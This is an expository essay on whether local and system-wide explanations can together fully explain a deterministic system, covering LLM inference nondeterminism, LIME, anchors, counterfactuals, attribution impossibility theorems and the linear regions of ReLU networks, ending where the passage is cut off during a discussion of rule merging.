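# Can local and system-wide explanations together fully explain a deterministic system?

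## What would it mean to explain everything a deterministic system does?

In a deterministic system, the full input fixes the output. A pocket calculator with a cleared display, for example, shows the same number whenever someone presses the same keys. Since chance plays no part, a complete account of such a system's behaviour exists in principle. Whether people could ever put that account in a form they would call an explanation is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge. Most recent writing on this question concerns neural networks, which are programs that multiply and add long lists of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, so no programmer chose them or wrote down what they are for. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network is in theory as deterministic as the calculator, but an engineer who can compute any of its outputs may still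 have no idea why it produced a given one.

### The function and its inputs

Mathematically, a deterministic system is a function f from a set X to a set Y. X is the input space, the set of all inputs the system could receive, whether or not it ever does. Y is the set of outputs. Most of the difficulty is deciding what belongs in X.

*Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey, calls a system deterministic when its current state and input allow only one next state. Its example is a button that turns a light on if pressed while the light is off. On an ordinary button, pressing it while the light is on turns the light off, so the press alone does not determine the result. If the current state counts as part of the input, each input has only one result, with (off, press) giving on and (on, press) giving off. For a series of presses, the starting state and the series together determine everything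 that follows.

A chatbot's input also includes more than the latest prompt. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text so far, so the earlier conversation is part of the input. Many systems also draw the next token at random from a list of likely ones, but the draws come from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic routine that starts from a number called the seed. If the input includes the prompt, the history and the seed, each input again has only one output.

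Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Determinism* (2021) that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines its inputs and behaviour. In a set of lecture slides, Lee credits the idea to Hermann Kopetz of TU Vienna. The distinction matters in practice when companies run language models. An operator can remove the random draws by having the model always take the most probable token, a setting known as greedy decoding or temperature zero. The seed then has no effect, but the same prompt can still produce different text.

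The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits of each number, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Adding one list of eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals, though the true sum is zero. On the graphics processors that run language models, the order of addition depends partly on how many requests are processed together in a batch, so a user's answer can change with how busy the server is.

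According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, some operations on graphics processors add numbers in whatever order their parallel parts finish, but a language model computing a reply normally uses none of them. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server returns the same outputs. The outputs look random to one user only because they also depend on other people's requests, which change the batch size. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different completions. After engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 runs gave the same completion.

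Hardware and batch size can meaningfully change a model's results even under greedy decoding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a coarse 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared single steps when a small model ran the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, while running the texts alone a second time changed none. They describe the differences as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than noise, which is consistent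 with their finding that batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics.

So the real machine departs from the ideal because the function is missing an argument. One remedy is to count the batch and the hardware as input, which makes X much stranger. The other is to force the arithmetic into a single order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from doing this. From here on, f stands for a system with one of these remedies applied.

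### Four things to explain

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. A deterministic system has several, which a small example can separate. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) imagine a neural network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, |x|, so that 3 and −3 both give 3.

A question about the network can concern a single output, such as why −3 gave 3. It can concern behaviour over a range, such as why the output equals the input for every positive number. It can also concern all inputs, such as what function the network computes, which is |x|.

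A full explanation also has to cover how the network computes its outputs. Suppose the network has two internal units. One passes positive inputs through and blocks the rest, the other reverses the input's sign and then does the same, and the network adds the results. A different device could square the input and take the square root. Both compute |x|, so their outputs alone could not show which device was which.

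In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) distinguishes the function a machine learning model computes, meaning its input-output profile, from the model itself, and both from the training that produced the model. Why training led to this model and not another is a further question about the system's origin. Räz also notes that an account of all input-output pairs entails the answer to every particular question about outputs, including which nearby inputs would have received a different decision. The answer to a particular question does not entail the full account. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a refused loan, where an explanation of the refusal does not give the applicant an understanding of the whole system.

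### Local and system-wide explanations

Erasmus and his co-authors define the contrast in terms of subsets. If explanation E has explanandum D and explanation E′ has explanandum D′, then E′ is local relative to E if and only if D′ is a subset of D. In their first example, Newton's law of gravitation, together with the masses and distances of the planets, explains the force between every pair of planets. A narrower law for the Earth alone is enough to explain the forces in pairs that include the Earth. The general law implies the narrow one, but not the reverse, and the forces the narrow law explains are a subset of those the general law explains.

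For the network, the system-wide explanation is f(x) = |x|, and the local explanation for positive inputs is g(x) = x. The local explanation is correct at 7, but at −7 it gives −7 while the network outputs 7, an error of 14. It is therefore reliable only because it is restricted to positive inputs. Its region of validity is the set of inputs on which it holds to a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, that region is every number from 0 upwards. With a tolerance of 0.1, it extends down to −0.05, where the local explanation gives −0.05 and the network outputs 0.05.

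A second local account, "the output is the input with its sign reversed", covers the negative numbers. The two accounts reproduce f everywhere once we add a selection rule, which states which account applies to each input (here, based on its sign). This is the simplest case of local explanations combining into a complete one. It works because there are two accounts and the boundary between them is obvious.

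The definition is comparative. An account of the forces among the planets is wide compared with the one about the Earth, but local compared with an account of all bodies. Taken literally, the definition even makes every explanation local relative to itself. Here, a local explanation is meant to explain X's behaviour on one input or on part of the input space, and a system-wide explanation is meant to explain all of X. Most of the literature calls the second kind "global". Neither term implies that the explanation is correct or that anyone can follow it.

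### Coverage, fidelity and error

Coverage, fidelity and intelligibility are separate properties. The coverage of a set of explanations is the part of the input space on which at least one of them holds. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the system does. Intelligibility is whether a person can understand and use the explanation. Mucsányi and colleagues list similar virtues, which they call generality, soundness and simplicity. They require a sound explanation to identify the true cause as well as match the outputs. The square-and-root explanation of the network with two units would get every output right but misdescribe how the network computes it.

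The rule g(x) = x is as intelligible as a rule can be and has perfect fidelity on the half of the number line it covers. The statement "the output is never negative" is just as easy to understand and is true of every input, but it doesn't specify what the output is.

Fidelity to outputs can be measured in two ways that give very different results. Worst-case error is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all x in X. Average error is the expected mismatch for inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. Erasmus and colleagues mention the squared difference between f and g, integrated over X, as a measure of their similarity, which belongs with the average measures.

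Suppose there are exactly a million possible inputs, the whole numbers from 1 to 999,999 and −500, and someone proposes g(x) = x as an explanation of what the network does on all of them. It is exactly right on every input except −500, where it gives −500 and the network gives 500, an error of 1,000. If every input is equally likely, the average error is 1,000 divided by a million, or 0.001, which few people would worry about. The mean squared error is 1, which still doesn't reveal the size of the error at −500. The worst-case error is 1,000. If the network is then used in a setting where half its inputs are −500, the average error rises to 500, even though neither the network nor the explanation has changed, while the worst-case error remains 1,000.

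The rounding experiments provide a real example of the same split, where retraining improved the average case but not the worst case. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty retrained models to prefer their first-choice token more strongly, so that rounding would reverse the top two tokens less often. Reversals fell by 35%, and the share of generated answers that differed anywhere between a solo and a batched run fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The remaining reversals happened at the same typical gap between the two tokens as before, and the largest disturbance from the hardware did not shrink.

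An explanation of everything a system does has to be judged by its worst case, because it has failed to explain any input on which it is badly wrong. For many other purposes, average accuracy is the right measure.

### The complete record

If X is finite, a lookup table that lists every input with its output easily meets that standard. Its coverage is total, and its average and worst-case errors are both zero. For the absolute-value network on the whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, the table has 2,001 rows. For any system of interesting size, the table would be far too long to write down, but one could instead provide the program, or the weights and the rules for combining them, which would also include the mechanism.

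With the table, a person can answer any question of the form "what would the output have been if the input had been different?" According to Räz, a global account answers questions of this kind. But someone could memorise all 2,001 rows without noticing that the sign of the input never matters, which is the only thing there is to understand about the system. A list of weights is little better as an explanation once there are billions of them.

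For this reason few writers think the record is enough, though they disagree about whether to call it an explanation. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the original network, used as an explanation of itself, as "by definition sound but not interpretable", and they observe that people who ask for an explanation usually want one or two relevant causes out of a very long list. Räz writes that citing the entire history that led to an output "is not an explanation", because nobody could grasp it. Erasmus and his co-authors hold that listing every weight and deducing the output does explain it, since in their view complexity never defeats explanation, and that what the listener lacks is understanding. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", since on either view a doctor given ten million weights still wouldn't understand why a scan came back positive.

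Both sides therefore want something shorter than the record. Räz points out that making an explanation graspable usually requires leaving facts out or deliberately distorting them, so the explanation may be wrong somewhere in X. For example, g(x) = x is easy to use but fails on every negative number. The lookup table is never wrong, but it doesn't help anyone understand the system. It remains an open question whether many simple accounts like g(x) = x, held together by some account of the whole, could match the table on every input and still be something a person can follow.

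## What does a local explanation claim, and for which inputs?

Anyone who knows that the absolute-value network computes |x| can see that the rule g(x) = x holds for x ≥ 0. When nobody understands a system, finding the inputs for which a rule holds can be harder than finding the rule.

For example, a local explanation of f(x) = x² could be its tangent at x = 1, the straight line that touches the curve there and has the same slope. The tangent is 2x − 1, so its error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)². With a tolerance of 0.01, it holds for x from 0.9 to 1.1. At x = −1, it gives −3, while the curve gives 1. The tangent at any other point a has an error of (x − a)², so each tangent holds over an interval 0.2 wide. Ten tangents, at −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9, cover the interval from −1 to 1.

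To work out how wide that stretch is without the curve's formula, someone with the tangent would also need to know how sharply the curve can bend. If the slope never changes by more than β for each unit of x, the tangent's error at distance r is at most βr²/2. For x², β is 2, so the limit is r², as before. If β were 200, the guaranteed stretch would shrink to 0.01 on either side. With no limit on β, the error could be any size at any input except 1.

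### Fitting a simple model near one input

To find a tangent, we need the system's formula, or at least its slope. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which requires only the ability to run the system. Many later methods either build on LIME or were developed in reaction to it.

Suppose a classifier labels messages as being about Christianity or atheism, and someone wants to know why it chose "atheism" for one of them. LIME treats the message as a list of words, each present or absent. It deletes words at random to make a few thousand variants, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear model, which adds up one score for each word present, to the classifier's outputs. The words with the largest scores are the explanation.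 In symbols, for an input x, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here G is a family of simple models and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the text version the penalty is infinite if g uses more than K words, so it acts as a cap on length. The term L measures how badly g matches f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

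Each z is a variant, z′ is its list of present and absent words, D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as variants get further from x.

A few local explanations can reveal a fault that an accuracy score does not show. In the religion example, the classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

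LIME's claim is limited to average fit. Among sums of at most K word scores, the fitted model is the best match to the classifier, or nearly the best, averaged over variants of this message weighted by their closeness to it. This doesn't limit the worst-case error, and the output doesn't show where the scores stop applying. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation can be faithful locally without being faithful globally, and that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the system is highly non-linear even close to x. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled variants and showing that figure to the user.

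The width σ can matter more than anything else. For example, we can explain the absolute-value network at x = 1 by drawing samples from a bell curve centred on 1 and fitting the best straight line. If the bell curve's standard deviation σ is 0.2, the slope is almost exactly 1. The slope falls to about 0.68 when σ is 1 and to about 0.08 when σ is 10. Each line is the best fit for its neighbourhood. A person would conclude from the first line that the output rises one for one with the input, but from the last that the input hardly matters.

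*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified LIME's random sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty in its results, since a second run draws different variants of the input. LIME can therefore give two different explanations of the same output from a deterministic system, unless the user fixes the random seed.

### Conditions that settle the output

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values determine the output, whatever values the other features take. It does not depend on sampling or distance. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) discusses a bank that turns down a woman for a loan, and a reduced version of this case is small enough to check by hand.

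Suppose the bank's system uses three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant earns at least €100,000, whether they are a man, and whether they have a conviction for fraud. It approves anyone without a conviction who earns at least €100,000 or is a man. Of the eight possible combinations of features, it approves three. It refuses a woman who earns €50,000 and has no conviction.

"Low income and a woman" is a sufficient reason for that refusal because the system refuses every applicant who fits the description, with or without a conviction. The description is also minimal because dropping either half would make it fit an applicant whom the system approves. The reason covers two of the eight possible inputs. A conviction is also sufficient for a refusal and covers four inputs, but it can't explain this woman's refusal because she doesn't have one.

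Asher and colleagues call this an abductive explanation, which they describe as a minimal set of feature values that, together with a logical description of the system, entails the output. Some writers call such explanations global because each one holds for every input with those values, but it covers only those inputs, so it counts as local here. Proving that no exceptions exist is difficult and can take a great deal of computation.

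An anchor explains a prediction with a rule that holds with high probability when its conditions are met. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed anchors in *Anchors*, partly to fix a weakness in LIME, their earlier method. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME may give the word "not" a positive score, which a user could easily carry over to another sentence where "not" makes the review negative. An anchor such as "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the model predicts positive" applies only to sentences that contain both words.

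Two numbers describe an anchor A for an input x. Both depend on a distribution D of altered inputs, which for text means sentences in which other words of the same kind replace some of the originals:

- precision(A) is the probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D among the inputs that satisfy A;
- coverage(A) is the probability that an input drawn from D satisfies A.

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and his co-authors set at 0.95. Their method looks for the anchor with the largest coverage. It estimates precision from samples, so the rule it finds meets the threshold only with high probability. In their user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations.

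An anchor has a clear boundary, but there can be exceptions inside it, and how many depends on D. The bank's system refuses all low-income applicants except men without convictions. If all four kinds of low-income applicant are equally likely, the rule "low income, therefore refused" has a precision of 0.75, which is too low for it to qualify as an anchor. If only 4% of low-income applicants are men without convictions, the precision is 0.96 and the rule qualifies, even though it doesn't mention sex and all its exceptions are men.

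The distribution can also consist of inputs very different from any the system will receive. For a photograph of a beagle, the method kept some patches of the dog and covered the rest with a different picture. Ribeiro and colleagues call the resulting images "quite unrealistic", though they showed that the classifier would still label a dog with a human body "beagle". According to the Alan Turing Institute's guidance on the method, it also has to divide continuous features into bands, and it may find no rule when the required precision is very strict or the system is very complex.

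### What would have changed the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The bank might tell the woman that with an income of €100,000 she would have got the loan. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal counterfactual explanation as the smallest change v to the input x for which the decision at x + v differs from the decision at x. It cites Wachter and colleagues (2017) for the method.

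If v really is the closest input to x that gets a different decision, the explanation covers more than two inputs, because every input closer to x than v must get the same decision as x. Günther and his co-authors call this a strong counterfactual. Working software, they observe, searches only until it finds some nearby input with a different decision, rather than the closest one. They call this a weak counterfactual, and it covers exactly two inputs. For the woman at the bank, with everything but her income held fixed, the strong version would mean that no salary between €50,000 and €100,000 was enough. If the search just stopped at €100,000, a salary of €60,000 might have been enough.

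Even a strong counterfactual can leave out what matters most. Asher and colleagues find several gaps in the statement about income. It assumes that everything else stays the same, though a fraud conviction would have blocked the loan at any salary. It doesn't list the other ways applicants in general get approval. They worry most that the decision may be overdetermined, meaning that at least two separate minimal changes would each have reversed it. The woman would have got the loan with a higher income, or on her present income if she had been a man, so a bank could hide its bias by truthfully citing only her income.

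The sufficient reason for her refusal doesn't allow this, because it includes both her income and her sex. If it left out her sex, changing her sex alone would reverse the refusal that the reason is meant to guarantee. When a reversal takes several changes at once, a sufficient reason can leave out some of the features involved, because it needs to include only one of them.

Asher and his co-authors define the complete local explanation as the set of all true counterfactuals for the applicant. They concede that nobody could take in this set if there were hundreds of features. They settle for a smaller set, within a chosen distance of the applicant, that corrects whatever she had misunderstood and reveals every prejudicial factor. Their formal results assume finitely many features with finitely many values. The simplest version also assumes that the features are independent and capture every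 causally relevant factor, though they acknowledge that both of these assumptions are false for typical learning systems. The bank's trick works without any of these assumptions, as long as there are two routes to approval.

### Does an approximation explain?

A sufficient reason is true of the inputs it covers. A LIME model is usually slightly wrong for almost every input, and philosophers disagree about whether such an approximation can be an explanation.

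Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare local approximations to scientific models. Newtonian physics, for example, is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. This does little harm because physicists know where it fails. Someone given a LIME model usually doesn't know where it fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. Without that knowledge, they write, the approximation is "at best" not comprehensible "and at worst misleading". They add that, within a known domain, a model offers more than an explanation of one decision because its users can answer their own what-if questions.

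They also explain why linear models in particular go wrong, using a borrowed example about insects and spiders. Someone who believes a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee won't change their mind on hearing that it has three wings, since it probably lost one. They may decide it is a fly if they hear that it has two. They would accept that it is a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single score for "wings" can represent this, because the importance of wings depends on how much their number changes and on the number of legs.

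The philosopher Andrés Páez makes the stricter objection that an explanation has to be true, so an approximation that misstates what the system does doesn't qualify, however useful it is. Another philosopher, Will Fleisher, replies that idealised models give understanding even though they misrepresent their subjects. Physicists know that gas molecules have size, but treating the molecules as points helps them understand why compressing a gas raises its pressure.

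Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that approximate explanations can produce scientific knowledge if they acknowledge their limits and survive empirical tests. Oh calls this position, which is close to Fleisher's, "bounded factivity". But Oh is mainly defending what scientists learn about nature through a model, such as a hypothesis about a disease, and separates this from factual explanation of the model itself. The defence is therefore of limited help when the system is the thing to be explained, because a correct discovery about a disease doesn't make a false account of the model true.

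Much of the disagreement goes away when a local explanation states its error tolerance and the region of inputs it covers. For example, "x² equals 2x − 1" is false at every input except 1, but "for x between 0.9 and 1.1, x² is within 0.01 of 2x − 1" is true, so someone who requires explanations to be true can accept it. The looser statement may still help a student picture the curve. But an account that has to be right on every input can use only the qualified kind of statement, which LIME does not supply.

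### What the theorems rule out

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, all pick the simple model that best matches the system over some neighbourhood of the input. They differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the mismatch. This helps to explain why methods give different explanations of the same output.

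Their "no free lunch" theorem follows from that. Let G be the family of simple models, and let d be the smallest worst-case error that any member of G can achieve over the whole input space. Then any explanation from G, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least d on some other neighbourhood. By the definition of d, every explanation is wrong by at least d on some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood around that input. For x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the best straight line is the constant 0.5, with a worst-case error of 0.5. Every line is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere on the interval, and the tangent at x = 1 is wrong by 4 at x = −1.

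The theorem concerns one simple model at a time, so it doesn't rule out a set of simple models with a rule for choosing among them. It also doesn't count against an explanation inside its own neighbourhood. When the system itself belongs to G, d is zero and the theorem sets no limit. Han and colleagues use this exception as a test. If a good method gives linear explanations, it should recover a linear system exactly.

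Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more damaging result about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the system just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

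In a system with one input number, completeness requires that input's score to equal f(x) minus the baseline output. At x = 0.5, with a baseline input of 0, the score is 0.25 for both f(x) = x² and f(x) = 1.5x − 2x². The first function is rising at that point and the second is falling, so a user can't tell from the score whether to raise or lower the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this as a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. A coin toss identifies each hypothesis correctly half the time when it is true, so its two success rates add up to 1. Their theorem shows that no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the system comes from a class rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions. Neural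 networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

This guarantee concerns the worst case over every system in a rich class, and training may not produce such cases. Bilodeau and his co-authors tested this on real data, using networks trained in the usual way. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at finding which way to change a feature and which features the output is sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The researchers propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the system many times to find out. For example, to learn whether a slightly higher income helps, one raises the income slightly and looks at the result.

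*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that feature attribution fails even on extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and so disputes the idea that complexity causes the failure. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

In 2025, Günther and colleagues extended the question to anchors and counterfactuals, asking whether an explanation reveals anything about the system beyond its output at x. They start with every function the system might be, given prior knowledge and that output, and discard those that don't fit the explanation. They count the explanation as informative if the remaining functions have a lower Rademacher complexity than the original set, and discarding a few odd functions isn't enough to lower it. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random labels.

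By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if we know only that the system is a differentiable function with bounded outputs. For example, the function x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of x, but its slope at 0 is 11, so the tangent at 0 is off by about 0.01 at x = 0.001. SHAP scores and anchors with less than perfect precision are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and weak counterfactuals are uninformative about both these trees and the differentiable functions. Collecting many uninformative explanations doesn't help. Günther and his co-authors conclude that these methods in their current form are hard to defend for auditing, or for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

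An anchor with 99% precision is compatible with any pattern of outputs on any finite list of other inputs, because a deep tree can confine its exceptions to tiny regions. The anchor therefore can't rule out a bad output on any particular input on that list. But if inputs are drawn from D, someone who relies on the anchor to predict the next output will still be right 99% of the time.

Anchors with a precision of exactly 1 and strong counterfactuals pass the test even for very rich classes of function. Each fixes the output across a whole region. Gradients also pass if the system's developer guarantees a limit on how fast the slope changes, either everywhere or within a stated distance of x. This limit is the β that determined the region for the tangent to x². Some accurate image classifiers have low curvature, so the condition can hold beyond toy functions, but Günther and his co-authors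 leave open how small β must be for a gradient to be useful in practice.

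## Can local explanations be added up until every input is covered?

If local explanations state which inputs they cover, someone could in principle keep collecting them until every input is covered. RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, raises a related possibility in a tutorial on explaining machine learning models. It accepts the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation of a model would make the model itself unnecessary, but suggests that there may be "an extremely large number of local explanations", each of which a person can understand, even if nobody can understand the whole model.

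That claim doesn't imply that the local explanations add up to anything. But the tutorial also lists completeness (applying in all situations) as a quality of a good explanation. No single local explanation applies in all situations, though a large enough collection might.

### What a full cover needs

Suppose each local explanation is a pair (Rᵢ, gᵢ), where Rᵢ is a region of the input space and gᵢ is a simple rule that stays within a tolerance ε of the system's output everywhere in Rᵢ. The pairs reproduce the whole system if they meet three conditions:

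- No gaps: every input in X lies in at least one region.
- Agreement: where regions overlap, their rules give matching outputs, to within the tolerance.
- Selection: a rule s assigns each input x to one region that contains it.

The combined explanation is then F(x) = g_s(x)(x), which means "find the region, then apply its rule". Its worst-case error is at most ε.

If every explanation is within ε of f(x) throughout its stated region, any two explanations agree to within 2ε wherever their regions overlap. A larger disagreement proves that at least one of them fails somewhere in its region. This check is useful, but it needs stated regions, which methods such as LIME don't provide.

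Unlike a local rule, the selection rule has to work for every input. For the absolute-value network it was "look at the sign", which applies to the whole number line. So the selection rule is a system-wide explanation, or at least part of one, even when all the rules it chooses among are local.

The rule for selecting which local explanation applies can also contain nearly everything there is to explain. The bank that refused the woman a loan has only two outputs, so two local explanations are enough: "the answer is yes" in one region and "the answer is no" in the other. Each is as simple as possible and always correct in its region. But the rule for deciding which region an applicant belongs to is the bank's entire lending policy. Simple local explanations are therefore no evidence that the system is simple, because all the complexity may be in the selection rule.

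If each region comes with a condition that anyone can check, such as "low income and a woman", a person can go down the list until a condition fits. The list of conditions then replaces a separate selection rule. But the person also relies on the list leaving nobody out, which none of the entries states. That is a fact about the whole input space, so even the best collection of local explanations needs at least one system-wide statement to be complete. How much more it needs depends on the system.

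### Majority and parity

Suppose a system receives three bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs whichever value is more common. If two bits match, the third can't affect the result, so "bits 1 and 2 are both 1" is a sufficient reason for the output 1. With three pairs of bits and two possible values, there are six such reasons, and each covers two of the eight inputs. Three reasons cover 111, three cover 000, and exactly one covers each of the other six inputs. Together the reasons cover every input, those that overlap always give the same output, and the rule for selecting a reason is to find two bits that match.

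This is close to the best case for adding up local explanations, but it gets worse as the number of bits grows. With 21 bits, a minimal sufficient reason consists of 11 bits with the same value. An input with exactly 11 ones or 11 zeros has only one such reason, so covering every input takes all 705,432 reasons. The whole system can still be described as "the output is the more common value".

A parity system, which outputs 1 if the number of ones in its input is odd and 0 if it is even, is harder to cover. Changing any single bit changes the output, so every sufficient reason must fix all n bits and covers exactly one input. For 20 bits, a full cover takes 1,048,576 reasons and is equivalent to the lookup table, even though the odd-or-even rule describes the system completely.

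The number of local explanations needed depends on which regions they may use. If all inputs with the same number of ones counted as a region, 21 local explanations would cover the 20-bit system, one for each number of ones from 0 to 20. But there would be little reason to divide the inputs this way unless we already suspected that only the number of ones matters, which is most of the system-wide explanation. Choosing regions that shorten the list may therefore require already understanding much of the system.

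### The linear pieces of a neural network

An exact and finite set of local explanations always exists for one large family of neural networks, those that use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is "on" and outputs z when its input z is positive. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. The two internal units of the absolute-value network are ReLUs.

A network with two such units can compute the tent map

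T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2), for x from 0 to 1.

When x is below 1/2, only the first unit is on, and the output is 2x. When x is above 1/2, both units are on, and the output is 2x − 4(x − 1/2), or 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tent.

The same reasoning works for a ReLU network of any size. Each input turns some units on and leaves the rest off. As long as that pattern stays the same, every unit either outputs 0 or passes its sum through, so the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, and its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Given the pattern in the earlier layers, each unit's switching point is a linear condition on the input, so the inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Every input has a pattern, so the regions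 cover every input, and neighbouring pieces agree where they meet because the function has no jumps.

For these networks, the hope in the tutorial is met without the approximation error of a LIME model. The selection rule is to see which units are on, and the obvious way to do that is to run the network, which already gives the output. The linear piece also shows how the output would change for small changes to the input, but it doesn't explain why this input falls in that region.

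The number of pieces can also be enormous. Feeding the tent map's output into a second copy of the map produces two tents side by side, because the first copy stretches each half of the interval from 0 to 1 over the full interval, and the second copy then folds each stretched half. Each additional copy doubles the number of linear pieces, so twenty copies use 40 units and produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, pieces.

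At x = 0.3, for example, the output is 0.8, and the exact local explanation is "the output is 1,048,576x − 314,572". This explanation holds only for x between about 0.2999992 and 0.3000002. A million similar statements would cover the rest of the interval.

This system also has a short description that covers every input. Multiplying x by 1,048,576 gives a whole number k plus a remainder r between 0 and 1. The output is r if k is even and 1 − r if k is odd. For x = 0.3, k is 314,572 and r is 0.8, so the output is 0.8. The selection rule is to compute k and check whether it is even. With this rule, two templates replace the million separate statements.

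### How many pieces do real networks have?

Matus Telgarsky used constructions like the repeated tent map to show that deep networks can produce exponentially many linear pieces with few units. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, point out that this exponential growth needs very special choices of weights. They studied networks with random weights, as they are before training, and counted the linear pieces along a line through the input space. On average, the number of pieces is proportional to the number of units times the length of the line. A typical network with 40 units would have a number of pieces along such a line on the scale of 40 rather than a million.

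In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick followed networks as they trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They counted the regions with different patterns of active units on planes through the space of images, each containing the origin and two training images. The count started near half the square of the number of units, as their theory predicted. For a network with 1,000 units, that would be about 500,000 regions, whereas worst-case limits grow exponentially with depth. Their experiments also suggested that networks in practice can fit random data only up to a limited complexity.

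These results are reassuring about lines and slices, but a full cover has to include the whole input space. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives the general form of the upper bound on the expected number of regions. For a network with n₀ input numbers and N units, the bound is of the order of (TN)^n₀ / n₀! when N is larger than n₀, where T is a constant that depends on the network's parameters, and 2ᴺ otherwise. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so for a network with only 100 units the bound is around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. The actual number could be much lower, but the theory doesn't guarantee a list short enough for anyone to read.

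According to the survey, researchers later found similar averages for maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several sums, and applied the results to the curved surfaces on which real data tends to lie. The results for these surfaces may matter more in practice, because most points in the space of possible images look like static, but they don't help with an explanation that has to cover every input.

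A system with fewer pieces is also not necessarily easier to explain. The repeated tent map has a million pieces but can be described in three sentences, because the pieces follow a pattern. A trained network with a few thousand irregular pieces might have no description much shorter than a list of its pieces.

### Merging local rules

If the full list is too long, one could try to combine similar entries. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) does this for classifiers of tabular data. It starts with one if–then rule for each of several hundred or several thousand inputs, produced by an existing local method. The algorithm then repeatedly tries to merge the two most similar sets of rules, measuring similarity by the share of covered inputs that the sets have in common. It keeps a merge only if the result scores better on a measure that rewards both accuracy and brevity.

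Merging uses two operations. "Join" combines rules with the same outcome by loosening their conditions. For example, "deny office clerks aged 50 or over" and "deny anyone aged 40 or over" become "deny anyone aged 40 or over". "Cut" handles overlapping rules with different outcomes by keeping the more faithful rule unchanged and removing the overlap from the other.

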